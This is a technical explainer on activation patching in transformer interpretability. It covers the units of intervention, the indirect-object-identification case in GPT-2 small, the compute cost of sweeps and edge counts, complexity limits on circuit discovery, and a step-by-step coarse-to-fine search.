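# Coarse-to-fine search with activation patching: choosing the unit of intervention and what it costs

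## What activation patching measures and which parts of a model it can act on

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input and saves its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. The experimenter then runs the network on a second input and overwrites one activation with the saved value partway through. If the output changes, that part of the network held information that the output depends on. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists many other names for the technique, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. Researchers in that field use it mostly on transformers, the architecture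 of current language models.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study, each vector has 768 entries. For each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token that could come next.

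Layers come in two kinds, which alternate. Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several heads working in parallel (12 per layer in GPT-2 small), and at every position $i$ a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Its output at position $i$ is

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

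Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, the softmax turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that maps the result back to the dimension of the residual stream. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the values determine what it reads from them. The sum runs only over $j \le i$, so no position receives information from a later one.

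A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. Each neuron computes a number from the stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream.

### One patch, step by step

The usual worked example is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced through GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...", which the model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right continuation becomes "John". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

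That score doesn't change when a head raises the logits of all names equally. It is also close to a linear function of the final residual stream, so it shows partial contributions. Probability is a riskier metric. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that it missed one of two heads that push against the correct answer, because the corrupted prompt had already lowered the probability of the right name to 0.03, leaving it almost no room to fall.

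TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an open-source interpretability library, reports scores for the same pair of prompts with "shops" in place of "store". The clean prompt scores +3.34, so the model gives "Mary" about 28 times the probability of "John". The corrupted prompt scores −3.20.

A unit is whatever part of the network a single patch overwrites. In this experiment, the unit is the residual stream entering layer 7 at the position of the second name.

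1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the score, −3.20.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches layer 7, replace the 768 numbers at the second name with the saved ones and let the model compute everything after that as usual.
4. Read off the new score. The change from −3.20 is the effect of the unit.

Researchers usually rescale the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the patch brought back the clean score in full:

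$$\text{recovery} = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Recovery scores near the middle of this scale can be misleading. A patch that only destroyed the model's ability to tell the names apart would give a logit difference near zero, which is a recovery of 0.49 on the numbers above. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also looking at the two logits separately. Results from a single pair are also noisy, so most studies average over many pairs. Across the tutorial's eight prompts, the model's lead for the right name ranges from 1.72 to 5.77.

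A sweep repeats the patch for every unit of one kind. When Nanda swept the residual stream over all layers and positions, the early layers showed an effect only at the second name. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last word, "to", without appearing at any word in between. Positions before the second name could not show an effect because the two prompts, and therefore their activations, are identical up to that point. Wang and colleagues attribute the move to a group of heads that detect at the second name that "John" is a repeat and write this information to the last position. There it changes the queries of later heads, which then attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

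The sweep alone would not have revealed this, because it only locates the information about which name came second. Nanda points out that quite different mechanisms could have produced the same picture. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) describes the same limit in Llama 3.1 8B. It reports that patching the residual stream identified the latest layer at which switching instructions still worked, around layer 16, but not the attention layers (13 to 16) that brought the instruction in.

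The choice of corrupted prompt also limits the result. A patch can only detect units whose activations differ between the two prompts, so this pair can't show how the model predicts that a name should come next. The pair also changes both the identity of the correct name and its place in the first clause. Using "Mary and John … Mary" as the corrupted prompt changes the identity but keeps the place the same. The choice of prompt makes a large difference in practice. Zhang and Nanda patched heads one at a time and, when they swapped the name in the second clause, detected one of the three main name-copying heads by logit difference. When they corrupted the two names in the first clause instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

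### Noising and denoising

The experiment above copies a clean activation into a corrupted run, which is denoising. Noising goes the other way: the experimenter runs the clean prompt, inserts a corrupted activation and measures the damage. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, put both on one scale by pairing recovery with

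$$\text{disruption} = \frac{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{patched}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Denoising tests whether a unit is sufficient to restore the behaviour when everything else starts out corrupted, while noising tests whether the unit is necessary when everything else is intact. The results can differ, most obviously when two units must work together or when either can substitute for the other. Nanda considers sufficiency the stronger evidence. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a unit's contribution by noising, and *reward-lens* (2026), a library for models that score other models' answers, uses noising by default.

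A successful denoising patch doesn't show that the patched unit computed the answer itself, because the saved activation already contains the results of all the clean computation that fed into it. Patching a single unit late in the network can restore the answer even when earlier units did most of the computation.

Both prompts in the John and Mary pair are ordinary IOI sentences, so swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" turns every noising experiment into a denoising one with the same numerical result. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat their own symmetric prompts this way and do not interpret the two directions as tests of necessity and sufficiency. Those terms fit better when the corrupted prompt does not require the behaviour at all, as when Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so no name was repeated.

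### How the units nest

A large unit can be divided into smaller ones in two ways. The first is to split an array of numbers. A head's output over the whole prompt divides into one vector per position, and each vector divides into coordinates. The second is to write a vector as a sum of vectors of the same dimension. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, an MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions plus a constant, and the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

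| Unit | What one patch overwrites | Smaller units inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one position | The whole running vector at one depth | Outputs of earlier layers; subspaces |
| Attention layer output | The layer's addition to the stream, at one position or all | Heads |
| Head output | One head's addition, at one position or all | Single positions; subspaces |
| MLP layer output | The layer's addition, at one position or all | Neurons |
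| Neuron | One number per position | Single positions |
| Subspace | The part of a vector that lies along chosen directions | Single directions |

An experimenter can also patch the parts of an attention head separately. Patching the query at one position changes which positions the head attends to from there, but leaves the values unchanged. Patching the value at a position changes the information the head would take from that position. Patching the head's output replaces the combined result. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) uses all three kinds of patch on a model that handles both images and text, restricting each patch to the processing of one token. An experimenter can also patch an edge, the connection from one unit's output to one later unit's input, so that only that later unit receives the change directly.

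A neuron is a natural unit because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Its 768 coordinates are therefore an arbitrary way to divide it, and a search below the level of the whole vector has to look for meaningful directions or subspaces spanned by several of them.

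Although an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, the effect of patching the whole layer need not equal the sum of the effects of patching each head separately, because later layers respond nonlinearly to their inputs.

### Why the residual stream needs single positions

The obvious way to start a coarse search would be to overwrite the entire residual stream, at every position, one layer at a time. This yields nothing. Let $H^{(\ell)}$ stand for the residual stream at all positions as it enters layer $\ell$. Each layer computes its result from that and nothing else:

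$$H^{(\ell+1)} = F_\ell\big(H^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Once the clean $H^{(\ell)}$ is patched in, every later layer computes exactly what it computed in the clean run, so the output is the clean output and recovery is 1 whichever layer is patched. The tutorial *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* also notes that such a patch amounts to running the clean prompt.

Patching most of the relevant positions gives nearly the same flat line. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studied a model that had to match options to descriptions. Copying the clean states of the option markers, names and descriptions together restored at least 0.86 of the score at every layer. Copying only the markers was far more informative, because it showed that everything the model needed from a name had reached the marker by layer 16 on one set of prompts and by layer 19 on another.

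A coarse search has two workable options. One is to patch the residual stream at a single position. Variengien (2025) did this at the last position, halfway up the network, with prompts that each held a story and a question. The model then answered the question from one prompt using the story in the other, which suggests that the patched vector held the question but not the story. Patching at either end of the network can give a result that is known in advance. The IOI prompts differ only in the second name, so patching that name's position before the first layer must give full recovery. Patching the final position after the last layer must also give full recovery, because the model reads its answer from there.

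The other option is to patch what a layer adds to the stream. We can safely swap an attention or MLP output at all positions at once, because the corrupted contributions of earlier layers remain in the stream and later layers receive a mixture. In one experiment on a 36-layer Qwen model, Rios-Sialer and colleagues replaced a layer's attention or MLP output at all 34 positions of the prompt and got one score per output. In their main patching experiment, they patched the residual stream at only one position, the last token before the model's choice.

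Patching smaller units makes a positive result more precise. Tracing an effect to head 9.6 at the last word is more informative than tracing it to attention layer 9, and tracing it to a direction inside that head's output is better still. But each exact patch requires a separate run of the model for every prompt pair, and the number of candidates rises steeply as the units get smaller. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Searching large units first, then testing the parts of only those that show an effect, avoids most of those runs but risks discarding a large unit whose parts mattered.

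## How many units there are at each level and what a full sweep costs

The number of units at nearly every level depends on four quantities: the number of layers $L$, the heads per layer $H$, the neurons per MLP layer $M$ and the prompt length in tokens $T$. In GPT-2 small, $L$ and $H$ are both 12 and $M$ is 3,072. The John and Mary prompt is 14 tokens long, and TransformerLens adds a start-of-text marker, so $T = 15$.

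The table also gives counts for two larger models. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model Meta released in 2024, has 16 layers, each with 32 heads and 8,192 neurons. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and 32,768 neurons.

| Level | Formula | GPT-2 small, 15 tokens | Llama-3.2-1B, 15 tokens | Chinchilla 70B, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP outputs | $2L$ | 24 | 32 | 160 |
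| Heads | $LH$ | 144 | 512 | 5,120 |
| Residual stream at each layer and position | $LT$ | 180 | 240 | 81,920 |
| Heads at each position | $LHT$ | 2,160 | 7,680 | 5,242,880 |
| Neurons | $LM$ | 36,864 | 131,072 | 2,621,440 |
| Neurons at each position | $LMT$ | 552,960 | 1,966,080 | 2,684,354,560 |
| Edges between heads and MLPs | derived below | 32,491 | 386,713 | 39,667,961 |

Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla, one for each neuron at each position. That is about 4,900 times the number for GPT-2 small on the John and Mary prompt. Chinchilla has 71 times as many neurons and its prompt is 68 times as long, so shortening the prompt can reduce the number of nodes nearly as much as using a much smaller model.

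An experimenter can also skip every position before the two prompts first differ, because patching there would change nothing. The John and Mary prompts first differ at the eleventh of their 15 positions, so only five positions need patching. That leaves 60 residual-stream units instead of 180, and 720 combinations of head and position instead of 2,160. Corrupting the names in the first clause revealed more of the name-copying heads, but it loses most of this reduction.

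### Counting the edges

The usual graph of GPT-2 small connects the token embedding, the 144 heads, the 12 MLP layers and the final output. Each unit takes the sum of all earlier outputs as input, so it has an edge from every earlier unit. A head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, so each earlier unit has three edges to that head.

Each layer adds 13 outputs to the stream, 12 from heads and one from the MLP. With layers numbered from 0, the heads in layer $\ell$ therefore read from $1 + 13\ell$ earlier units, where the 1 is the embedding. The MLP in the same layer comes after the heads and also reads from those 12. The three groups of edges are:

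$$\text{into heads: } 12 \times 3 \times \sum_{\ell=0}^{11} (1 + 13\ell) = 36 \times 870 = 31{,}320$$

$$\text{into MLPs: } \sum_{\ell=0}^{11} (13 + 13\ell) = 13 \times 78 = 1{,}014$$

$$\text{into the output: } 1 + 13 \times 12 = 157$$

The edges add up to 32,491, the number that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) give for GPT-2 small in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) counts 28,512 edges from one head to another in the same model, about 88% of the total. That matches the derivation, which multiplies 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer by 144 pairs of heads per layer pair and three inputs per head pair.

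The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. Llama-3.2-1B has 3.6 times as many heads as GPT-2 small but 12 times as many edges. (The Llama count treats every head's key and value inputs as separate, although groups of four heads share them.) Splitting edges by position raises the total again, but grouping tokens into spans limits the increase. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) divides each IOI prompt into nine spans and treats a phrase such as "gave a drink" as one span.

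Few of these edges matter for any one behavior. Other researchers had found a circuit in GPT-2 small that makes the model complete a span of years with a later year. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes this circuit as 262 edges, which is 0.8% of the graph. More than 99% of the runs in a full sweep would test edges outside the circuit.

### From counts to forward passes

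A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. Each exact patch needs one for every prompt pair, so a sweep costs about

$$\text{cost} = U \times P \times C$$

where $U$ is the number of units, $P$ the number of prompt pairs and $C$ the cost of one forward pass. The clean and corrupted runs add only two passes per pair.

Doubling the length of the prompt doubles the number of units at any level that separates positions and at least doubles the compute needed for each pass, so the whole sweep takes at least four times as much compute. Sweeping a larger model also takes more compute because, as Hanna and colleagues point out, it has more edges and each pass requires more compute.

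Nanda uses GPT-2 XL as an example, which has 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 entries wide. Heads in this family of models have 64 dimensions, so each layer has 1,600 / 64 = 25 heads and the model has 1,200. On a 100-token prompt, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes per prompt pair. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from gradients, using about as much compute as four forward passes, so Nanda calculates a speedup of 30,000 times.

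He calls the comparison "somewhat unfair", since nobody has to run the exact search that way. An experimenter could first patch each head across all positions, which takes 1,200 passes, and then split only the important heads by position. If ten heads mattered, the second step would take another 1,000 passes. The total of 2,200 passes is about 55 times smaller than 120,000, but still takes 550 times as much compute as the gradient estimate.

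Part of each pass is unnecessary. A patch in layer 30 leaves layers 0 to 29 unchanged, so the experimenter can save the residual stream from the unpatched run and start at layer 30. If the units are spread evenly over the layers, this halves the average computation per patch. A patch at position 60 likewise leaves positions 1 to 59 unchanged in every layer. If their keys and values are saved as well, the average patch at a single position takes about a quarter of the computation of a full pass. These shortcuts don't change the results, but they reduce the computation only by a constant factor, and the number of patches stays the same.

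Batching can also save time, by running many copies of the prompt on the GPU at once, each with a different unit patched. A short prompt in a small model leaves most of the GPU idle, so a hundred copies may take little longer than one, even though they need a hundred times the arithmetic. Once the GPU is fully busy, doubling the batch doubles the time. A large model with a long prompt can reach that point with only a few copies. Memory also limits how large the batch can be.

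Even with such savings, the finest sweep is far from practical on Chinchilla. Running 2.7 billion passes on 1,024 tokens each means processing 2.7 trillion tokens, about twice the 1.4 trillion on which DeepMind trained the model. A forward pass takes roughly a third of the computation of a training step on the same tokens, because training also needs a backward pass that takes about twice as much. Patching every neuron at every position for one prompt pair would therefore take about 65% of the computation used to train Chinchilla. Reusing earlier layers and positions would reduce this to roughly 16%.

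One pair is rarely enough, and Kramár and colleagues note that averaging over a distribution of pairs can multiply the compute required by a large factor. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, found that their method, which does not use patching, typically gave stable results after averaging over 10 to 100 inputs. If patching needed a similar number of pairs, the GPT-2 XL sweep would take 1.2 to 12 million passes.

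### What the cost has meant in practice

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared ways of finding the edges behind a behavior and left out any method that needed more than a week to run. It therefore reports scores for exact patching of every edge on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, but not on Gemma-2 2B or Llama-3.1 8B. Llama-3.1 8B has about 1.6 million edges by the derivation above, so patching each one on 100 prompt pairs within a week would require 263 forward passes per second.

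Even where exact patching finished, the compute it needed may have hurt the results. The benchmark ranks edges by their measured effects, keeps the top ones, overwrites the rest with activations from a second prompt and measures how far the model's behavior moves from normal. It repeats this for circuits of several sizes and combines the results into one score, where 0 is best and random edges score about 0.7. Exact patching had the best score on IOI in GPT-2 small, 0.02, but it scored 0.49 on the same task in Qwen, where the best gradient methods scored 0.01 and 0.02.

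*MIB* offers two possible reasons for the gap. Exact patching was slow, so it ran on fewer examples, and measuring each edge alone may not predict what happens when many edges change together. The gradient methods also score each edge alone, so the second reason cannot explain the gap on its own, and the shortage of examples seems the more likely cause. A sweep that is exact for every prompt pair can still give a poor ranking if it covers too few pairs.

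Some searches cannot make full use of batching. ACDC, introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery*, starts at the output and works backward through the graph, testing one edge at a time and removing it if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Each test takes a forward pass and depends on which edges the algorithm has already removed, so the tests must largely run in sequence. Hsu and colleagues write that ACDC could in principle treat a head at each position as a separate unit, but that this would take prohibitively long.

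Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, timed ACDC in their library, CircuitKIT. ACDC took 3,322 seconds for discovery and evaluation on IOI in GPT-2 small, while edge attribution patching, a gradient method, took 66 seconds. ACDC also recovered fewer of the known IOI heads. Seth and colleagues attribute its low scores to their protocol, which forced a variable set of edges into a fixed number of heads and MLPs.

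### Heads against neurons in CircuitKIT

CircuitKIT can search a model at two levels. The coarser one gives a score to each head and each MLP layer, and the finer one gives a score to each "neuron". Seth and colleagues write that the finer level has a higher discovery cost, but their own timings on Llama-3.2-1B show almost no difference:

| Method | Level | Units | Discovery time | Behavior retained |
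|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | Heads and MLPs | 528 | 82 s | 0.958 |
| Edge attribution patching | Neurons | 1,179,648 | 77 s | 0.893 |
| The same with integrated gradients | Heads and MLPs | 528 | 140 s | 1.000 |
| The same with integrated gradients | Neurons | 1,179,648 | 147 s | 1.000 |

The last column gives the share of the normal score that remained when the library kept the top 70% of units and patched corrupted activations into the rest. Both methods use gradients to score units, so the number of passes through the model doesn't depend on the number of units. With exact patching, the finer level would have needed 2,234 times as many passes.

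The simpler gradient method was less accurate at the finer level, but no slower. The difference in accuracy was larger in a harsher test that set everything outside the selected units to zero. In that test, the method scored 0.22 at the coarser level and −0.35 at the finer one. The negative score means the remaining model did worse than on corrupted prompts. These results come from one model, one task and one random seed, so they don't establish how much accuracy is usually lost.

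CircuitKIT uses "neuron" more broadly than the first table does. Its total for Llama-3.2-1B includes the model's 131,072 MLP neurons and another 1,048,576 units, which are the 2,048 output entries for each of the 512 attention heads. Under CircuitKIT's default setting, the units of an MLP layer are the 2,048 entries of its output rather than its 8,192 neurons. *MIB* likewise uses "neuron" for a single entry of any hidden vector, so neuron-level results can mean different things depending on which entries a study counts.

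### Pairs and larger sets

A sweep measures each unit alone and therefore misses effects that appear only when several units change together. Suppose either of two heads can supply the right name. Corrupting one does no damage because the other takes over, and only corrupting both reveals that they matter. If $e(a)$ is the effect of patching unit $a$ and $e(a,b)$ the effect of patching both units in the same run, the interaction between them is

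$$I(a,b) = e(a,b) - e(a) - e(b)$$

Patching two units together takes one forward pass, the same as patching one, but there are many more combinations to test. A level with $n$ units has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which gives 10,296 pairs for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, 2.3 million for its heads at each position and 679 million for its neurons. The heads alone form 487,344 sets of three and 481 million sets of five. There are $2^{144}$, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, sets of heads of all sizes.

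*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) observes that existing methods score each edge separately, and proposes estimating the effect of changing several edges at once. Learning a mask also avoids testing every combination. The mask assigns each edge a number that controls how much of the original activation passes through, and training adjusts all the numbers together to preserve the behavior with as few edges as possible. *MIB* tested one such method. It scored 0.03 on IOI in Qwen, far better than exact patching of single edges, but it needed too much memory to run on the larger models with an 80-gigabyte GPU, even with one example at a time. Learning a subspace inside an activation also uses training instead of testing units one by one, and the compute it needs depends on different factors.

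### What complexity theory rules out

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that no efficient algorithm can find the right set of units in general if P is not equal to NP, as most computer scientists assume. The proofs concern multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made only of layers of neurons, and treat each neuron as a unit.

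One of the problems they analyze closely resembles activation patching. The input is a network, a target prompt $y$, a set $X$ of other prompts and a limit $k$. The task is to find at most $k$ neurons such that, when these neurons take their activations from $y$ and all others take theirs from $x$, the network gives its answer to $y$ for every $x$ in $X$. Adolfi and colleagues prove three things about it:

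- **The problem is NP-complete.** Any algorithm that solves every case must, on some networks, take time that grows faster than any polynomial in their size. The version that must work for all possible inputs, and not only a given list, is at least NP-hard.
- **Looking only for small sets in simple networks doesn't remove the difficulty.** Testing every set of $k$ neurons among $n$ takes on the order of $n^k$ runs. One might hope for an algorithm whose exponent stays fixed as $k$ grows. Under a standard assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, none exists, even for networks with few layers, few outputs and small weights.
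- **Approximation is hard too.** No efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or one whose size comes as close to the minimum as the user likes. The proofs also rule out three kinds of algorithm that may sometimes fail or run for too long.

These results apply to using a list of single-unit effects to find the smallest set of units that produces the behavior. They don't apply to an ordinary sweep, which tests $n$ single units in $n$ passes.

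These are also worst-case results. They show that no efficient algorithm works on every network, but the search could still be easier in a trained network such as GPT-2 small if the network has a regular structure. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the available evidence is against it, since existing methods often disagree with each other and find circuits that don't reproduce the model's behavior. The proofs also don't cover attention heads, although Adolfi and colleagues argue that the results bear on searches for neurons in transformers, which contain multilayer perceptrons.

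### What remains possible

The version with a fixed list of prompts is NP-complete, so an experimenter could translate it into satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions. Programs that solve satisfiability problems often work well in practice despite the worst-case difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues suggest this approach but do not test it on a language model.

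An experimenter who doesn't need the smallest set can look for any set that produces the behavior and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to the set. Adolfi and colleagues call such a set quasi-minimal and prove that an algorithm can find one in polynomial time. Patching no neurons leaves the original answer, and patching all of them gives the target answer. If the experimenter adds neurons to the patch in any order, the patch must therefore go from failing to working at some step, and the neuron added at that step is essential to the set. Repeatedly halving the range in which the change occurs would find such a step among GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons in about 16 tests.

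The drawback is that the rest of the set may contain any number of neurons that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding such sets, and that this helps explain why its circuits can look convincing and still include unnecessary parts.

Exhaustive testing is also feasible when the list of candidates is short. Adolfi and colleagues prove this for testing whether a behavior survives the removal of any $k$ neurons from a given list. The time grows exponentially with the length of the list but only polynomially with the size of the network. A list of 20 candidates has about a million subsets, whether the network has thousands of neurons or billions, and cutting the list to ten reduces that to 1,024.

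## Running the search by hand, from layers and positions down to parts of heads

Researchers usually reach a short list of candidates through a series of sweeps, each over smaller units than the last. As a rule of thumb, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse units such as the residual stream, moving to finer ones, and patching individual edges last to see which units affect each other. They give little argument for this order. Nanda's practical reason is that splitting only the units that showed an effect saves many forward passes. The beginner's tutorial *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* also starts with the residual stream, but its reason is that the first thing to find out about a new behavior is where in the network the relevant information travels.

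A full search by hand has five steps:

1. Patch the residual stream at each layer and position.
2. Patch the attention output and the MLP output of each layer.
3. Open the layers that showed an effect and patch their heads one at a time, across all positions.
4. Patch the heads with the largest effects at each position separately.
5. Patch the queries, keys, values and attention patterns of those heads.

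IOI in GPT-2 small is a useful test case because Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads with a different, more thorough search. The TransformerLens tutorial ran every step except the fourth on eight prompts, so comparing its results with theirs shows what a quick search finds and misses.

### Where the information is

The first sweep shows, for each layer, which positions hold the information that distinguishes the two prompts. On IOI, this information is at the second subject token (the name in the second clause) until around layers 7 and 8, where it moves to the last token. Patching the position that holds the information at a given layer restores the clean score almost completely.

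This result justifies continuing the search for two reasons. The information is at one position at a time, so the later steps can ignore most of the prompt. It also moves within a few layers without stopping at any token in between, so some heads in those layers must read from the second subject token and write to the last token.

Results are less tidy for other behaviors. The beginner's tutorial used the prompt "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex". GPT-2 small's top predictions for the next word are verbs, but it ranks "Hart" well above any other name. When the corrupted prompt had a different surname, the effect moved from the surname to the last token mostly around layer 10, but partly in earlier and later layers. When the first "Alex" differed instead, the effect moved to the position of "Hart" in layer 4 and reached the last token around layers 5 and 6. The tutorial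 then switched to a two-layer model that could just about do the task. In that model, each movement happened within a single layer. This made the search easier, but the heads it found belong to the smaller model and may have no counterpart in GPT-2 small.

If no single position restores much of the score at any layer, patching smaller units is unlikely to help. The information may be spread over several positions, or the two prompts may differ in more than one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using prompts that differ only slightly while exploring, because this narrows down what information each unit carries.

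The first sweep can start with every third layer. On the John and Mary prompts, only the last five positions can show an effect. Patching these at layers 0, 3, 6 and 9 takes 20 passes and places the move between layers 6 and 9. Patching layers 7 and 8 takes another 10, so the sweep takes 30 passes instead of the 60 needed to patch every layer.

### Which layers write it

The first sweep doesn't show which layer wrote the information, so the second patches each layer's own contribution. An experimenter can patch each of the 24 attention and MLP outputs at all positions at once, or at one position at a time, as the TransformerLens tutorial did.

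The tutorial found that early attention layers mattered at the second subject token and later ones at the last token, and that almost nothing mattered elsewhere. Attention layers 7 and 8 had clear effects, which fits the move seen in the first sweep. Layer 9 also helped the right answer, while layers 10 and 11 did not.

Patching the MLP layers had little effect, except for MLP 0, where the effect was large. That is a poor reason to start patching neurons. The tutorial suggests, on limited evidence, that the first MLP layer in GPT-2 small acts as an extension of the token embedding, and that later layers use its output to identify the word at a position. If so, MLP 0 would matter at the changed word on almost any task. Patching it on a pair of prompts from an unrelated task would be a quick way to check.

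Small effects from patching individual layers don't show that the model can do without those layers together. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of any single MLP layer after the first with its average over similar sentences, the model still did the task well, but it failed when they did this to all of them at once. They left the MLP layers for later work and concentrated on the heads.

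An experimenter should rank layers by the absolute size of their effect when choosing which to search in more detail, since a layer that lowers the score is also involved. The experimenter may still miss a layer whose heads have opposite effects, because these can cancel out and leave the layer's total effect below the threshold.

### From layers to heads

The third sweep shows which heads account for a layer's effect. The TransformerLens tutorial patched all 144 heads and looked more closely at the ten with the largest absolute effects. It describes three groups: 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 in the early layers, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 in the middle, and 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10 near the end. (Head 9.9 is head 9 of layer 9, counting both from 0.) All ten are in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found:

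| Role | Heads | Where they act |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an earlier copy of the current word | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second subject token |
| Copy each word's identity to the next position | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after the first mention of the subject |
| Use that copy to detect the repetition (induction heads) | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second subject token |
| Steer later heads away from the repeated name | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token |
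| Copy the remaining name to the output (name movers) | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token |
| Lower the score of the name they attend to | 10.7, 11.10 | Last token |
| Mostly take over when the name movers are disabled (backup heads) | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last token |

There is no standard threshold for keeping a head. The tutorial's top ten is a convenient round number. Wang and colleagues kept backup heads whose effect exceeded 2%, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. A better threshold is based on how much the results vary between prompt pairs. The experimenter can split the pairs into two halves and compare the rankings. If many heads pass the threshold in one half and fail it in the other, the threshold is too low or there are too few pairs. This check takes no extra passes if the experimenter has saved the results for each pair.

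A threshold that worked for layers may be too high for heads. Suppose a layer has a recovery of 0.24, spread evenly over its 12 heads. Each head would then have a recovery of about 0.02, and a threshold of 0.05 would reject them all. To catch this, the experimenter can patch all the selected heads of the layer together and compare the result with patching the whole layer. If much of the effect is missing, the experimenter should lower the threshold for that layer.

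The direction of patching also affects which heads pass. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a unit C that works only when A and B both work. Denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C, while noising finds all three. If either A or B is enough, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C. Trying both directions before rejecting a unit is therefore worthwhile, except with symmetric prompts like the John and Mary pair.

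Backup heads can also make an important head look weak. Heimersheim and Nanda cite earlier work in which other components made up for about 70% of a disrupted component's contribution. At that rate, noising a head that supplies 0.3 of the score would have an effect of only 0.09, so a search with a threshold of 0.1 would miss it.

### Positions and parts of heads

The fourth sweep shows the positions at which each selected head acts. It adds little on IOI because, as Nanda notes, each head acts mainly at one source position and one destination. Sweeping the layer outputs by position will already have shown the likely destination.

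This step is more useful with several corrupted prompts. In the two-layer model, the beginner's tutorial patched every head at every position, using three corrupted prompts that each changed one of the three names. Head 0.2 mattered at the position of "Hart", and only when the first "Alex" had changed. Head 0.1 mattered at the last token when either "Alex" had changed. Head 1.6 also mattered there, and replacing its output with the one from the prompt with the other surname made the model prefer the wrong surname. These results suggested that head 0.2 copies information from the previous word, head 0.1 detects the repeated name and head 1.6 copies the surname to the output. The attention patterns supported all three guesses. Head 1.1 also helped write the surname, but its attention pattern didn't show how.

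The fifth sweep separates where a head attends from what it copies. In the TransformerLens tutorial, patching the values reproduced the effects of the middle heads, while patching the attention patterns reproduced those of the early and late heads. The two effects added up to roughly the effect of patching a head's output. A large gap between that sum and the output effect would have meant that the pattern and the values matter in combination.

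The choice of prompts explains much of this division. The John and Mary prompts are identical in the first clause, so every head has the same keys and values there in both runs. The late heads copy a name from the first clause, and the early heads attend to the subject's first mention or the word after it, so patching either group's values at those positions changes nothing. The middle heads attend from the last token to the second subject token, which is a different name in each prompt, so their values there differ between runs. A corrupted prompt with new names in the first clause would probably have made the late heads' values matter as well.

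The same reasoning helps explain the late heads' attention patterns. The keys in the first clause are the same, so the change in how these heads divide their attention between the two names there must come from the queries at the last token. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by patching the edges from the middle heads to the name movers' queries.

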